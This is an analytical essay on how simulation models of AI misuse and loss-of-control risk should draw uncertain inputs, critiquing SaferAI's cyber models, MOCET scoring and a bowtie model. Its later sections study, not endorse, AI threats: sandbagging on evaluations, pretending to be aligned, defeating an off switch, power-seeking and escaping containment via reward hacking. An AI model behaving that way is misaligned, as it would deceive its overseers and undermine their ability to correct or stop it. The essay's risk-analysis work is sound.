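| Evaluation | AI model | Tasks | Never solved | Mixed | Always solved | r |
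|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUA-SWE*, web | GPT-6-Astra | 36 | 25% | 14% | 61% | 0.79 |
| *CUA-SWE*, games | GPT-6-Astra | 29 | 38% | 28% | 34% | 0.63 |
| *CodeActionBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 12% | 28% | 60% | 0.52 |
| *CUA-SWE*, games | GPT-5.6-Sol | 29 | 69% | 28% | 3% | 0.44 |
| *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* | Qwen3.8-Max | about 3,000 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.41 |

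These results support neither redrawing, which sets the correlation to 0, nor an all-or-nothing ability, which sets it to 1. But redrawing is the worse mistake in a model with many attacks. With 100 attacks, even a correlation of 0.41 makes the standard deviation more than six times what redrawing gives.

Two AI models with similar average success rates can differ in how correlated their results are across runs of the same task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests AI models on aircraft emergency procedures, found two with averages of 58.9% and 59.4%. The first succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks, and the second on only 42.5%. Across 12 AI models and 73 tasks, 30.6% of the model-task pairs had both successes and failures. Of the steps an AI model left out in failed runs, between 44% and 89%, depending on the model, appeared in at least one of its other two runs of the same task,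 so the model was able to perform those steps and happened to omit them.

Three attempts are too few to classify a single task, because a task that succeeds one time in ten will fail all three 73% of the time and look impossible. More attempts uncover more mixed results. In *Bank-World* (2026), four AI models each made eight attempts at 25 banking tasks, and 61 of the 100 model-task combinations included both successes and failures. By contrast, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding model on 263 tasks, between 6 and 31 times each, and 59% of the tasks never succeeded. It warns that a task with a one-in-ten chance of success still has a 43% probability of failing all eight of eight attempts. The correlations in the table are less sensitive to the number of attempts because they use pairs, but those based on 25 to 36 tasks are rough.

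The correlations also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. A mix of very easy and very hard tasks will give a high correlation for almost any AI model. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, the spread of success probabilities across tasks also differs from uncertainty about one task. An analyst can use the spread to estimate that uncertainty only by judging that the attack step is like a task picked at random from the evaluation. An analyst who makes that judgement should draw one success probability from the spread and use it for all the attacks.

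### Using test results as inputs

Runs of the actual attack step are better evidence. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved one of AISI's ranges in 6 of 10 attempts. If the analyst starts by treating every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this result gives a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5 and a mean of 58%. For this version, the program draws one probability from that distribution per world and uses it to draw the outcome of each attempt. Ten failures in ten attempts would give parameters 1 and 11 and a mean of 8%, so the analyst shouldn't set the probability to zero just because every attempt failed.

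Running the same tasks more times reduces only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and calculated the standard error of the average success rate, or how far the estimate is likely to be from the true average. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025. Accounting for which attempts shared a task gave 0.073, nearly three times as much. More attempts kept shrinking the first figure, even though the simulation still covered only 20 tasks. An analyst who uses the smaller figure in a risk model makes the redrawing mistake before running the model.

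AISI's test networks have no active defenders. If real networks are harder to attack, they may be harder for every attacker, so the difference in difficulty is another fixed unknown for the program to draw once.

Luck also matters less when attackers can try again. GPT-5.5 solved one range in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. If the AI model can't do the step at all, retrying doesn't help. So when attackers can easily retry, most of the uncertainty about an attack comes from the fixed part, and the analyst should simulate the retries instead of using the single-attempt rate. Luck becomes important again if a defender notices the first failure and locks the attacker out.

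### Unknowns that persist across model generations

A simulation that covers several years will usually include several generations of AI models. Knowing what one generation can do would tell the analyst a lot about the next, but not everything.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example of abilities carrying over from one version of a model to the next. They tested a Qwen model before and after extra training, using 507 tasks that imitate business work such as customer support at a bank. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though some of these changes were due to luck. The average rate rose in all five business areas. But when each version had 20 attempts per task, the two solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. The training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do, and it still couldn't do most of the tasks it had been unable to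 do before.

A program can represent this with a shared component, which it draws once per world, and a separate component for each generation. Take the small misuse model, in which the expected annual loss is $2 million or $18 million at even odds, and suppose that a new generation replaces the old one every year for ten years. Each world has a shared value, either $2 million or $18 million. Each generation takes the shared value with probability w and otherwise draws its own value at even odds:

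```
repeat 10,000 times:                 # one world
    shared = pick(2, 18)             # $ million, once per world
    for each generation:
        if random() < w:
            annual_loss = shared
        else:
            annual_loss = pick(2, 18)
```

With w at 0, this is a full redraw each year. With w at 1, it is a single draw for all ten years. The expected loss over ten years averages $100 million either way, but its spread depends heavily on w:

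| Chance w that a generation takes the shared value | Standard deviation of the ten-year expected loss | Chance that all ten years are $18 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full redraw each year) | $25 million | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | $46 million | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | $59 million | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | $73 million | 30% |
| 1 (single draw) | $80 million | 50% |

Any single year has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $8 million in every row. An analyst who checked the results only one year at a time would not notice which value of w the program used.

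This version makes the first and tenth generations as alike as the first and second. If that seems wrong, each generation can instead take the *previous* generation's value with probability w. When w is 0.9, neighbouring generations have a correlation of 0.9, the first and last have a correlation of 0.39, and the standard deviation of the ten-year expected loss is $68 million. If later generations are likely to keep an ability, the program could draw once per world the generation in which it first appears.

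The speed of progress also needs a component shared across years. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take human experts, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one AI model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If growth continued for three years, task length would increase about 440-fold with a doubling time of 4.1 months and 150-fold with one of 5.0 months. Drawing a new doubling time each year would hide much of this difference, because fast and slow years would partly cancel.

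Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above the trend. AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In the simulation, an isolated jump would belong to the component for one generation, while a faster trend would belong to the shared component and raise the forecasts for every later generation. An analyst who is unsure can give each explanation a probability and have the program draw one per world.

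### What depends on the purpose of the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that sorting quantities into categories is a practical matter. Their definition depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty, so the same quantity can change category when someone builds a model for a different purpose, as the copper content of the weld did. Li and colleagues conclude from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's paper that analysts must be very clear about their assumptions.

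Engineers face this question when they calculate reliability. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* considers a calculation of what proportion of many systems will meet a requirement, where each system has its own loads, dimensions and materials. It suggests that the input distributions may need to include only the variation between systems and exclude uncertainty about a single system.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many of the next 50 AI models, from many different developers, will be able to carry out a certain attack step, and past releases suggest that about 10% will. The regulator's program should draw the ability separately for each AI model, which gives about 5 capable ones, usually between 1 and 9. Now suppose an insurer has 50 clients who all face attacks from users of one AI model, and also puts the chance that it can carry out the step at 10%. The insurer's program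 should draw the ability once, so that either all 50 clients face a capable AI model or none do. The regulator may also need a shared draw if the 10% is itself uncertain or if developers tend to copy each other's methods.

The analyst thus has to use the model's purpose to set the period and population it covers before sorting any inputs. The analyst also has to judge how finely to divide AI models into versions, how much one generation has in common with the next, and how much detail to include. For instance, a program could calculate each target's defences from its security budget, or treat the differences between targets as random. Some inputs are hard to classify even after these choices. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) found such inputs in a reactor safety study and examined whether classifying them differently would change the conclusions.

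Once the analyst has made these choices, they determine whether two simulated attacks share a value. For example, an outside researcher who has no access to an AI model and sees no way to test it could call the uncertainty about its ability aleatory under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition. But all attackers using that version would share the same model, so the program would still have to draw its ability once.

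Earthquake engineering analysts treat a building's strength and stiffness as random because they vary from one building to another, but must not redraw them for each earthquake. Beck (2024), in *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, holds that each draw should be simulated with every earthquake record, so 100 draws and 50 records require 5,000 simulations. Averaging over the building's properties separately for each earthquake conflicts with the usual assumption that failures in different earthquakes are independent, because a building that is weak in one earthquake will be weak in the next.

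## Checking models of AI misuse

Anyone checking a published model of AI misuse can ask what the program draws at random, how often it draws each value, and what its output describes. SaferAI's nine cyber risk models draw their fixed unknowns once per run but leave out chance variation. A biosecurity score called MOCET treats what looks like a fixed unknown as chance variation.

### What goes into SaferAI's cyber models

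The nine models cover phishing, data theft, denial of service, ransomware, sabotage of power companies and espionage by attackers ranging from lone amateurs to leading nation states. The best documented model describes ransomware gangs of about ten people. They break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in software exposed to the internet, copy the victim's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

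Murray and colleagues estimate the chance that an attack succeeds using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The program multiplies the chances of success at each tactic that an attack needs. Each chance assumes that the attacker has succeeded so far. This assumption matters because an attacker who has got in is probably facing a weak network, so the chance of succeeding at the next tactic is higher than it would be at an average company.

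A gang may also have to use the same tactic several times in one attack, and a method that worked on the first machine is likely to work on the second. Drawing a separate result for each use would miss this dependence. The models instead use a single probability, estimated by experts, that covers all uses of the tactic in an attack. This simplifies the code but makes the experts' question harder to answer.

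In the ransomware model, the most likely values without AI are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying them gives about $102 million of damage a year. To find out how AI would change these values, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges. They then had to revise them after a group discussion.

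That was too much work to repeat for all nine models, so for the other eight SaferAI simulated five experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of people with different security backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where the two panels can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed less with each other. Disagreement between experts is part of the uncertainty about the fixed unknowns, so a panel that disagrees too little makes the output too narrow even if the program draws everything at the right point.

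In the prompt printed in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues ask for the mean success rate over attempts by different attackers against different defences, to keep chance variation out of the ranges for probabilities.

Murray and colleagues' range for the average cost of recovering from an attack is supposed to describe a fixed unknown, but it also includes some chance variation. They put the average at between $0.3 million and $1.5 million, and they widened this range partly because costs vary so much from year to year. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average for companies of all sizes rose by about half between 2023 and 2024 and then fell by almost half in 2025. Including this variation does little harm in a model of a single year, where every attack shares that year's average. A ten-year model would need to separate the yearly variation from the fixed unknown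 and draw it afresh each year.

### A single loop

The program needs a probability distribution for each factor, but an expert supplies only a best guess and a range. For probabilities, SaferAI fits a beta distribution. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum. Its mean is the minimum, plus four times the most likely value, plus the maximum, all divided by six. If the number of gangs could be from 0 to 50 and was most likely 10, the mean would be 15.

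In simplified form, the simulation looks like this:

```
repeat 100,000 times:                      # one simulated world
    expert   = pick_one(experts)
    gangs    = draw(expert.gangs)
    attempts = draw(expert.attempts)
    damage   = draw(expert.damage)
    success_chance = 1
    for each tactic:
        success_chance = success_chance * draw(expert.chance[tactic])
    record gangs * attempts * success_chance * damage
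```

The program does not loop over attacks, so it cannot redraw anything from one attack to the next. It also doesn't use chance to determine whether an attack works, since, as Murray and colleagues state, all the randomness reflects uncertainty about the parameters. They say in a footnote that they left out a two-loop simulation, among other extensions, to keep a first version simple and not because it would be inapplicable.

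### Why the program samples one expert at a time

The line that picks an expert is easy to overlook, but it keeps the program from drawing a new expert for each factor. Some experts think AI will help criminals a lot and others think it will help only a little, and an expert with a high estimate for one step will often have high estimates for the others. With a new expert for each factor, high and low estimates would partly cancel within every run.

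Suppose an attack has five steps. One expert gives each step a 50% chance of success and another gives each step 90%. If the program picks one expert at random for the whole run, the attack's chance of success is 3% with the first expert and 59% with the second, for an average of 31%. If it picks an expert separately for each step, the average chance per step is 70%, and the average for the attack is 17%. The standard deviation of the attack's chance of success across runs also falls, from 28 percentage points to 12.

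Picking one of nine experts separately for each of ten factors would allow about 3.5 billion combinations of answers, nearly all of which mix several experts' views. According to the methodology paper, experts may imagine different mechanisms when they estimate parts of an attack, so the combined estimates may describe no coherent scenario. Using one expert's answers throughout each run avoids this mixing.

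It doesn't deal with errors that recur across a single expert's answers. An expert who overrates AI's help with getting into a network may, for the same reason, overrate its help with taking control of it. The methodology allows shared causes, such as the attacker's skill, to affect several steps, but Murray and colleagues kept the cyber example simpler. Because the program draws each tactic's value from its own distribution, such errors partly cancel.

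The effect could be considerable, because the ranges are wide. For three tactics in the ransomware model (getting in, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights), the 5th percentile is below 20% and the 95th is above 92%. If three steps each have a chance of success between 10% and 90%, with all values equally likely, the average chance of completing all three is 12.5% with separate draws and 20.5% with a single shared draw. The truth for the ransomware model probably lies between fully separate and fully shared draws, since an expert can be wrong about one step for reasons unrelated to the next.

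The same question comes up when someone totals the nine scenarios. Each simulated expert answered for all nine, so the program should pick an expert once and use that expert's answers for every scenario. If each scenario had the same standard deviation, the total's standard deviation would be three times that figure if the results were independent and nine times if they were perfectly correlated.

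### What the output says about annual damage

Murray and colleagues publish the results of 100,000 runs of the ransomware model with the simulated experts. The figures below assume that the gangs have full use of the best AI available in October 2025.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
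| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.44% | 1.63% | 15.13% |
| Expected annual loss | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The middle column gives the mode, or most likely value, not the mean. The two can be far apart in lopsided distributions like these. The means of independent quantities can be multiplied to get the mean of their product, but this generally doesn't work for modes. Multiplying the modes for all the tactics, including the final one in which the victim pays, gives a success chance of 3.7%, more than twice the 1.63% in the table. The 6.4% for attacks without AI is a product of most likely values, so it isn't comparable with the 1.63%, and the two figures don't show that AI makes attacks less likely to succeed.

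The outer columns enclose 90% of the simulated worlds, so if the simulated experts' estimates are sound, the last row implies a 5% chance that the *expected* annual loss is above $1.75 billion. It doesn't mean that there will be a loss of that size one year in twenty.

The output therefore doesn't directly support claims about the probability that annual damages exceed a given amount. The report on the cyber models acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer such a probability. Whether the output can approximate that probability depends on how much chance variation the program leaves out.

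### When leaving out luck matters

With many attempts, luck adds far less uncertainty than the unknown success chance, so leaving luck out of a program makes little difference. If there are 1,000 ransomware attempts in a year and each has a 1.63% chance of success, about 16 succeed, with a standard deviation of 4 due to luck. Raising the success chance from 0.44% to 15.13% raises the expected number from 4 to 151.

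The figure of 4 is slightly too low because the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent once the average success chance is known. Gangs differ in skill, so a year's results depend partly on which gangs happen to be active. If 12 gangs shared the 1,000 attempts, and the standard deviation of their success chances equalled the average, luck would contribute about 6 successes instead of 4. That is still small compared with a range of 4 to 151.

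With few attempts, luck contributes more variance than the unknown success chance does. The range in the table is close to that of the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19 from the earlier calculations, which has a mean of 5%. For a beta distribution, the two variances are equal when the number of attempts equals the sum of the parameters, which is 20 here.

| Attempts per year | Standard deviation of successes, luck left out | Standard deviation, luck included | Luck's share of the variance |
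|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 50% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 2% |

Mistaking expected annual losses for actual losses can distort the chance of exceeding some amount much more than it distorts the standard deviation. Suppose state-backed hackers make five attempts a year to black out a large region, each success costs $1 billion, and the success chance follows the same beta distribution. The expected annual loss reaches $1 billion only if the success chance is at least 20%, which is true in 1.4% of simulated worlds. A reader who took this 1.4% for the chance of losing at least $1 billion next year would greatly underestimate the risk, because the chance of at least one success is 21%.

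For 1,000 attempts, the corresponding error is negligible. The expected number of successes is at least 100 in 13.5% of worlds, and the chance of at least 100 actual successes in a year is 13.8%.

SaferAI's single loop therefore suits common crimes such as ransomware better than rare attacks by states. In one of the nine models, a state attacker cuts off power to about a million customers, costing billions of dollars. Such attacks are presumably far less frequent than ransomware, so even if every parameter were known exactly, whether one happened in a given year would still depend on chance.

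Luck can also matter in a model with many attempts if a few attacks cause most of the damage. Suppose that 42 ransomware attacks succeed in a year, which is roughly what the modes for gangs, attempts and success chance imply, and that one success in a thousand spreads out of control and costs $1 billion. The single loop would add $42 million to the loss in that world, but 96% of such years would have no such disaster and 4% would lose at least $1 billion. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, not the full variety of attacks.

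### A shared set of instructions

In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) try to estimate how many people would be hurt if untrained attackers followed an AI model's instructions for a chemical or biological weapon. They split the instructions into steps and treat each step as a Bernoulli trial, a random event that either succeeds or fails with a fixed probability. They then multiply the steps' success probabilities to get the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.

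For one weapon, using instructions from a small, openly available AI model, this chance is 0.82%. Weighting it by the casualties in past attacks gives 18.94 expected casualties per attempt. Kim and Potluri then assume 30 attempts a year, taken from the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, which gives about 568 expected casualties a year.

They estimate how likely a step is to work by comparing its text with earlier test questions and checking how often AI models answered similar ones correctly. But a written step is either right or wrong, so if the AI model has given 30 people the same instructions and one essential step is wrong, all 30 will fail. The 0.82% would then describe uncertainty about a single text, and the program should make one draw for all 30 attempts.

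The assumptions behind the score make this reading more natural. Kim and Potluri assume that attackers can't check the facts and don't ask follow-up questions or request several answers to choose from. Attackers who did these things might each find and correct an error in their own way, and their results would then be less closely linked.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.9918³⁰, or 22%. If they depend entirely on the same instructions, the chance is 0.82%. The true chance is probably between the two, because a language model can give different users different answers, and people following correct instructions can still make mistakes. The middle row of the table shows one such case, where the instructions have a 10% chance of being right and, if they are, each attempt has an 8.2% chance of success.

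| How the 30 attempts are related | Mean successes per year | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Instructions shared, with luck in carrying them out | 0.25 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Instructions decide everything | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.82% |

Kim and Potluri report only means, and the mean is the same in every row, so their published scores don't depend on how the 30 attempts are related. But anyone who used the same inputs to calculate the chance of an attack in a given year, or how bad the worst plausible year would be, would have to decide which row applies.

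The same mean can also describe situations that a government would prepare for in very different ways. Kim and Potluri suggest comparing the yearly score with familiar statistics such as deaths in road accidents, which they put at 44,534. Road deaths come from very many separate accidents, so each year's total is fairly close to the average. But 568 expected casualties could mean no casualties in 78% of years and about 2,300 or more in the others, or it could mean a 99.2% chance that the instructions never work and a 0.8% chance of about 69,000 casualties every year for as long as the 30 attempts continue.

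Multiplying the average chances for the steps can also make the mean itself wrong, because it ignores that an AI model that understands a subject better tends to get more of the steps right. For example, ten steps with a 62% chance each give about a 0.84% chance of completing all ten. If that 62% were an average over two equally likely cases, one with a 90% chance per step and one with 34%, the chance of completing all ten would be about 17%.

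Kim and Potluri also asked two annotators with PhD-level expertise to rate the instructions. For a second weapon, the annotators put the chance of success at 16.5%, while the automated method gave 1.18%. A link between the steps could explain why the annotators' figure was higher. But it can't be the whole explanation, because for the first weapon their figure was 0.5%, slightly below the automated 0.82%. Kim and Potluri call the scores order-of-magnitude estimates. Replacing 1.18% with 16.5% would multiply the second weapon's score by 14, and a single mean doesn't show that uncertainty.

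### Asking what follows if AI has a capability

An analyst can keep a fixed unknown out of the simulation by asking what the risk would be if the unknown had a particular value. Murray and colleagues describe two 2025 reports of this kind from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. One, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, concerns computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The other, by Righetti alone, concerns bioterrorism. A typical question is how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could complete a certain difficult laboratory task.

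This avoids redrawing because the capability is a premise of the question. An expert who imagines a world in which AI can write an effective worm will imagine it for every attacker and every target in that world. The analyst then needs a second estimate, the credence that the premise is true, and combines the two at the end:

```
P(loss ≥ L) = q · P(loss ≥ L | capable) + (1 − q) · P(loss ≥ L | not capable)
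```

Here q is the analyst's credence that AI has the capability, and L is any size of loss. Suppose q is 20%, and the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in a year is 30% if AI has the capability and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 6.4%. If tests later raise q to 60%, the overall chance becomes 18.2%, and the analyst can calculate this without questioning the experts again.

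The two estimates are also useful separately. A company about to test its AI model can see from the 30% how much depends on the result. It couldn't see this from the 6.4% alone, which could equally describe a steady risk that no test would change.

SaferAI's cyber models are conditional in the same way, because their experts assume a specific benchmark score for the AI. In the program, the benchmark score comes first and feeds into the other factors. Each run therefore uses one score throughout, even if an analyst replaces a known score with a probability distribution.

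Murray and colleagues suggest that such a distribution could represent either uncertainty about an AI model's ability or the use of several AI models with different abilities. The two cases need different code. In the small misuse model from earlier, suppose half the attackers use an AI model that gives them a 2% chance of success and half use one that gives them 18%. The expected annual loss is then known to be $10 million. A program that drew one ability per run would instead report equal chances that it is $2 million or $18 million. This error is the reverse of redrawing a fixed unknown, because the program draws one value for all attackers when the value differs between them.

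Multiplying by the probability that a capability exists, instead of conditioning on it, gives the right chance of a single event but can give the wrong chance of two events both happening when they depend on the same capability. Anna Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in a framework that Murray and colleagues summarise, multiply the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows. Suppose a capability has a 10% chance of existing and, if it exists, two kinds of harm each have an independent 50% chance. Each harm then has an overall chance of 5%. The chance of both is 2.5% (10% × 50% × 50%), but multiplying the two overall chances gives 0.25% (5% × 5%).

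The same issue could arise with safeguards. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues propose that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that attackers get past the safeguards. This would give the right mean, but no run would show the full loss, as with the filter that a published method could defeat for every attacker. The program should draw the state of the safeguards once per run.

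Conditioning removes only the unknown specified in the question. Even when the benchmark score is given, it remains uncertain how well the benchmark predicts success against real companies, and any error in that prediction affects every attacker who uses the AI model. The score may also understate the AI model's ability, because the testers didn't elicit its best performance or because it deliberately performed badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, once modeled explicitly, would matter more than any other parameter, because it would make the estimates from every risk model too low at once. A program that covered several scenarios would have to draw the size of that underestimate once, before running any of them.

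## Checking models of loss of control and of catastrophe over years

A ransomware model can redraw a fixed unknown for each of thousands of attacks. Loss of control over advanced AI, as most models define it, happens at most once, so the program has no second event to draw for. But it can still redraw an unknown at each place where that unknown appears in the model, and a model that runs over months or years can redraw one at each time step. Redrawing at each place affects a bowtie model in which the chance of losing control by 2070 is about one in eight.

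### Six paths to loss of control

A June 2026 preprint presents the model. A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left, and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may stop a threat from causing the event, and barriers on the right may limit the damage.

For each of six threats, the program draws the chance that the threat arises and the chance that each barrier against it fails. It multiplies these to get the probability that the threat leads to loss of control, then adds the six results to get the overall probability of losing control. Every input has a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. The table gives the average of each distribution.

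| Threat | Chance it arises | Barriers, with the chance that each fails | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, compute controls 40%, scalable alignment 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18.3% | Safety testing 50%, international governance 55%, compute controls 40% | 2.0% |
| AI pretends to be aligned | 21.7% | Corrigibility training 60%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, scalable alignment 45% | 2.9% |
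| AI's values become impossible to change | 12.7% | Oversight protocols 55%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, scalable alignment 45% | 1.6% |
| AI defeats its off switch | 14.7% | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare kill switches 60%, compute controls 40% | 2.3% |
| People use an aligned AI as a weapon | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Corrigibility training teaches an AI to accept correction, interpretability is the study of what happens inside it, and scalable alignment methods are those that keep working as AI grows more capable. The developers ran the program 1,000 times and report a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

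That interval is surprisingly narrow. Each input is uncertain by a large fraction of its value. For example, scalable alignment could fail 35% to 55% of the time. The developers also cite a survey in which estimates of the same risk ran from 10% to 80%. They attribute the narrow interval to the barriers and the chosen distributions, and in their conclusion they take it as a sign of robustness "under the given assumptions".

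### One barrier drawn three times

Scalable alignment is a barrier on three of the six paths. The program draws the barrier's chance of failure separately for each path, so in a single run alignment methods might fail 37% of the time against an AI that improves itself and 53% of the time against one that pretends to be aligned. Compute controls also appear on three paths, and international governance and interpretability on two each, so the model's 17 barrier entries describe only 11 different barriers.

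If these ranges express doubt about how well a barrier works, an analyst who has overrated alignment methods has probably overrated them on all three paths. Nuclear engineers call this a state-of-knowledge correlation when it occurs between components such as pumps, and here it occurs between barriers. Because no path uses the same barrier twice, ignoring the correlation makes the spread wrong but doesn't change the average.

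The published ranges are enough to calculate the size of the error. The figures below were recalculated from those ranges and are not the developers' own results. The intervals assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

| How the inputs vary | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry drawn separately | 12.9% | 1.14 points | 11.0% to 14.8% |
| Each repeated barrier drawn once and shared | 12.9% | 1.36 points | 10.7% to 15.1% |
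| All six paths rise and fall together | 12.9% | 2.73 points | 8.4% to 17.4% |

The interval in the first row should match the published one but is slightly wider, so the program may not use exactly the ranges in the published table. Correcting the plain mistake, as in the second row, increases the standard deviation by only about a fifth. From these two rows alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the redrawing hardly matters.

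The third row shows the most that links between paths could matter. It leaves the inputs within each path independent but assumes that if one path is riskier than expected, the other five are too, by corresponding amounts. The correct figure is somewhere between the second and third rows, and there is reason to think it is well above the second. The developers derived several of the threat probabilities from the same few sources, including forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. If it arrives earlier than those forecasts predict, several threats are more likely than the model assumes.

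The developers' sensitivity analysis comes close to showing this. When they set all six threat probabilities to their lowest values at once, the chance of losing control fell to 8.2%, and at their highest values it rose to 17.9%. These are extremes, so they aren't directly comparable with a 90% interval. If the threat probabilities moved together between their 5th and 95th percentiles, with the barriers fixed at their averages, the chance would range from 9.6% to 16.4%. That range is more than twice as wide as the published interval, even though it leaves out uncertainty about the barriers.

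In the same analysis, they tested scalable alignment by changing all three of its entries together, which moved the result by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. So they treated it as one quantity when they tested its effect and as three when they calculated the interval.

The developers list the independence of the barriers among their assumptions and warn that it may lead the model to underestimate correlated failures. They also read the slightly longer upper tail of their results as a sign of such failures, but it can't be, because the program contains none. Multiplying independent uncertain numbers produces a longer upper tail by itself, and several of the threat ranges are already skewed upwards.

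In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) simulate AI agents breaking out of a test environment and keep two levels of draws separate. They draw 300 sets of model coefficients and hold each set fixed for 10,000 runs of every security set-up, while the other inputs change from run to run.

### When a barrier works everywhere or nowhere

Sharing the draws does not settle what a 45% chance of failure means. For a smoke alarm, it would mean that the alarm fails in 45 of 100 fires. For scalable alignment, the developers cite, among other things, Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which gives a 40% credence that building aligned systems will prove much harder than building misaligned ones. That credence concerns a single fact, which, if true, is true on every path.

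Suppose scalable alignment either works or fails, with a 45% chance of failing. If it works, it blocks three of the paths, and the chance of losing control is 6.8%. If it fails, the chance is 20.4%. The average is still 12.9%, but both 6.8% and 20.4% are outside the published interval.

Treating all four repeated barriers the same way gives a much wider range. There is about a 7% chance that all four work, in which case no path leads to loss of control, because every path has at least one of them. There is a 5% chance that all four fail, and the six paths then add up to 48%. Real barriers don't work or fail so completely, and alignment methods could work against one threat and not another. But the example gives some idea of how much the width of the result depends on whether a barrier that works on one path also works on the others. A triangular distribution from 35% to 55% doesn't represent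 that dependence.

Loss of control can happen only once, so a bet on whether it will happen depends only on the mean, which is the same in every version. The width of the interval matters for judging how much people could still learn. A reader of the published interval would conclude that no discovery about alignment could move the estimate by more than about two percentage points, and that research to settle the question has little value. In the version where alignment either works or doesn't, finding out which would lower the estimate by 6 points or raise it by 7.5.

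For the right-hand side of the bowtie, the developers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. They describe this figure as conditional on losing control and take it as evidence that the barriers against damage mostly work, but their formula multiplies each consequence by the chance of losing control. The figure is low mainly because that chance is about one in eight. Without that factor, the sum is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences as though one loss of control could cause several of them.

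### Mixing forecasters' answers

Froolow's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, an earlier attempt to put a distribution around AI risk, derived much more uncertainty from its inputs. It competed for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund seeking arguments that could change its estimates. The essay started from Carlsmith's model, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps. These run from the feasibility of building AI systems that can plan and act strategically, through the incentives to build them and the difficulty of aligning them, to a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

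Froolow collected people's estimates for each of six steps and built "synthetic forecasts" from them. Each synthetic forecast multiplies one estimate per step, and the six estimates may come from different people. Many such forecasts together give a distribution of risks. The risk was below 1% in about 33% of the synthetic forecasts and above 35% in about 8%.

Each synthetic forecast is a simulated world, and the essay doesn't redraw anything within it. But it does mix different people's answers in the same forecast. SaferAI's cyber models avoid this by sampling one expert at a time. If some people are pessimistic about every step, mixing their answers with other people's makes both the average risk and the share of very high risks too low.

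### Which average gives the chance of catastrophe

The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, and most of the dispute was about how Froolow had calculated it. It is the geometric mean of the odds, found by converting each of the n forecasts from a probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

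The choice of mean mattered a great deal for the prize. A critic who worked at the foundation behind the fund, but had no part in the judging, pointed out that 9.65% was about what the fund already believed. The essay challenged that belief only because it used the geometric mean.

To illustrate the critic's objection, suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. Out of 200 such situations, we would expect 100 to have the 1% risk and produce one catastrophe, and 100 to have the 49% risk and produce 49. That is 50 in 200, or 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who used 9% would turn down a bet that paid $80 if a catastrophe happened and cost $20 if it didn't, although the bet gains $5 on average.

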